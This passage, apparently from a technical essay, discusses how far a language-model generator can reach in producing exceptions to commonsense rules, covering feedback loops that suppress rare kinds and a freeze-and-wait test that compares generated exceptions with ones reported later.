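The requirement that the number of exceptions be finite is also doubtful, as McCarthy's rowboat example illustrates. A builder can make the number finite by grouping exceptions into broad families, but finding all five families in a grid would not mean much.

A corollary is that if the loop's updates never add anything to the generator's support, the loop will never find anything outside the support it started with. This follows almost directly from the definition of support. A closed grammar therefore cannot get to closing time by running longer. The corollary excludes very little for a language model, which gives some tiny probability to almost any sentence. Avestimehr and colleagues say the relevant limit is then effective support, meaning what the model is likely to produce with the computing power available.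 No theorem can determine that for a particular model and prompt, so the builder has to measure it.

NOVA's result about feedback is more useful in practice. If accepted results repeatedly gain an advantage over an undiscovered one, the undiscovered one may never appear, even though the generator could have produced it at the start. Suppose a kind of exception has a 1 in 1,200 chance per item, each batch has 20 items, and feedback cuts that chance by a tenth after every batch. The expected number of appearances over an endless run is

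(20 / 1,200) × 1 / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 0.17,

so the loop has at most a 17% chance of ever producing it. Without the feedback, the loop would produce it sooner or later. Avestimehr and colleagues show that pulling every update back towards a fixed starting distribution prevents this loss. A builder who feeds accepted exceptions into later prompts can get a similar effect by drawing part of each batch with the original prompt.

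This precaution preserves the generator's original reach, but extending it requires something else, such as a person who suggests a new direction. Avestimehr and colleagues also concede that their model treats discoveries as separate items and leaves out conceptual reframing. Finding a new kind of precondition often involves reframing, because somebody has to see that several odd cases fail for the same reason.

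### Freezing the generator and waiting

A builder can test a generator's reach directly by comparing its output with exceptions that turn up later:

1. Freeze the generator, including its model version, prompts, filters and definitions of kinds, and record the date.
2. Produce a fixed number of items, such as 10,000. Without a limit, almost any exception would count as within a language model's reach.
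3. Have other people collect exceptions that come to light after that date, from incident reports, support requests and users' questions. The collectors should not see the generator's output or its list of families.
4. Have raters confirm that each collected exception is real and describe the precondition that failed.
5. Have judges decide whether the generator produced that kind, could have produced it but did not, or has no way to express it.

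The judges need a fairly narrow definition of "same kind", fixed in advance. If any missed step counts as "procedural", the generator will seem to reach almost every exception. The builder can check for leniency by mixing in decoys that the generator certainly did not produce and counting how many the judges still match.

Suppose the collectors find 120 exceptions of 48 kinds, and the generator had produced 24 of those kinds, accounting for 84 of the exceptions. It covers 70% of the exceptions (95% confidence interval 62% to 78%, if they are independent) but only half of the kinds, so it mostly produces the common kinds. Even if it had covered all 120 exceptions, it could still miss up to about 2.5% of future ones.

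This test weights exceptions by how often people run into them, whereas the Good-Turing estimate weights them by how often the generator produces them. It also separates the kinds of exception that the generator could have produced but did not, which call for more items or better prompts, from the kinds it cannot express, which call for a new variable or a new source. Its main weakness is that people report failures that are harmful or funny and may never notice the rest.

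The comparison in Yang and colleagues is a partial precedent, since it checked a model's list against concepts gathered without the model. But it dealt with topics rather than exceptions, and its comparison lists did not come from later failures. A builder could also run the test retrospectively by asking a model trained before February 2026 for exceptions to the rule that a short trip is easier on foot. If the model never mentions errands that require bringing the car, it would have missed the car-wash question. Someone who has not heard of that question should write the prompts, because a single hint about cars would spoil the result.
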